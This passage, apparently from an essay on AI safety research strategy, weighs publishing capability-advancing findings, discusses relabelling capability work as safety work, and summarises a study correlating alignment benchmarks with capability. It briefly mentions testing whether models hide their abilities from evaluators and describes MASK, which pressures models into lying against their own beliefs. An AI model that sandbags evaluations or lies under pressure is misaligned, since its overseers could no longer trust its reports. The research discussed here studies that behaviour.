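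A simple calculation shows what such a finding has to achieve. Suppose AGI is *n* months away and a finding brings it *d* months closer, but also makes all remaining safety research more productive by a fraction *g*. The safety field would have done *n* months of work at its old rate. It now does the equivalent of (1 + *g*)(*n* − *d*) months, so it gains if

*g* > *d*/(*n* − *d*).

If AGI is ten years away and publishing a finding brings it six months closer, safety research has to become about 5% more productive to make up for the lost time. If AGI is three years away, it has to become 20% more productive. The same finding can therefore be worth publishing when AGI is far off but harmful when it is close.

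Human feedback may well have passed this test in 2017. Much later safety research studies models trained with it or tries to correct its faults, so a gain of 5% is easy to believe. But whether it passed also depends on whether it brought AGI only about six months closer. Someone who believes that ChatGPT's success started a race several years early would conclude that it failed.

The case for recruiting people to do such work is weaker today, even for those who think Christiano was right. AI companies now have a strong commercial reason to pay for methods that make their products follow instructions, and they employ thousands of people who can develop them. A capability researcher who moves into this kind of alignment research may do almost the same work as before, for the same commercial reasons. The move adds more to safety if the new work has little commercial value, such as testing whether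 a model hides its abilities from its evaluators.

### Old projects with new labels

The doctoral student in Tübingen noticed that some academics wanted credit for working on safety but had not changed what they worked on. The student had once done this too, thought that people usually did it without meaning to deceive anyone, and recommended pointing it out kindly.

The temptation to relabel other work as safety work grows as safety attracts more money and prestige. A grant for alignment research gives a professor a reason to describe an old project as alignment, and a company can present a product improvement as a safety improvement. A participant in the March discussion had seen people borrow the names of promising research directions to attract staff or investment, or to deflect political criticism, and therefore found it hard to recommend any direction in public.

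*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check such labels. Safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as safety improvements, which is easy to do because the two often go together. For example, a more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, so it will probably do better on a reliability test even if nobody has tried to make it safer.

For the test, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then reduced each model's 12 scores to a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, which means that models good at one subject were usually good at the others.

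Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety benchmark score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

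Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences did a poor job of separating alignment from capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62. Each benchmark's correlation with the computing power used to train the models was almost the same as its correlation with capability. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

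This is not surprising, because people prefer answers that are correct and well written, and more capable models produce more of them. Even before their final training for conversation, some of the best models scored higher on MT-Bench than many finished chatbots. Ren and colleagues concluded that if the most dangerous alignment failures persist as models improve, these benchmarks do not measure them.

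The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, so Chatbot Arena might fall into the low group. Many of the models were also closely related, which weakens the evidence further. The correlations also don't establish a cause. A company that can afford a larger model can also afford more safety staff, so its models might rank higher on both lists for separate reasons.

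A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. An AI system that misunderstands instructions can do damage, for example. But the correlation suggests that understanding of instructions will probably improve as companies build more capable models, so the safety field gains little by recruiting people to work on it. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valuable either, since one that scored models by tossing a coin would have no correlation with capability.

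A grantmaker can use the same idea to judge a single project. Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark, up from 60 for its previous model. If other models as capable as the new one average 74, greater capability can explain 14 of the 15 points. If they average 62, the company has probably found something that other developers should copy.

Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would pass. They set out plausible arguments for and against counting several research areas as safety work, and concluded that such arguments predicted the measurements poorly. A researcher can therefore mislabel a project in good faith. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

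The models in the study are now long out of date, and researchers have since tried to build tests that a model cannot pass through capability alone. In 2025, Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by casting it as a publicist for a company with a secret. A model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it sincerely repeats a mistake. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer could not get a good score just by training a bigger model.

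Relabelling also hides leakage, because counting safety researchers by job title includes people who do capability work under a safety title. Suppose a quarter of the 357 MATS alumni in safety and security jobs mainly make AI systems more capable. The true numbers would be about 268 in safety and 134 in capabilities, or one capability recruit for every two safety recruits. That is still far below the limit of ten, but four times the leakage that MATS reports.
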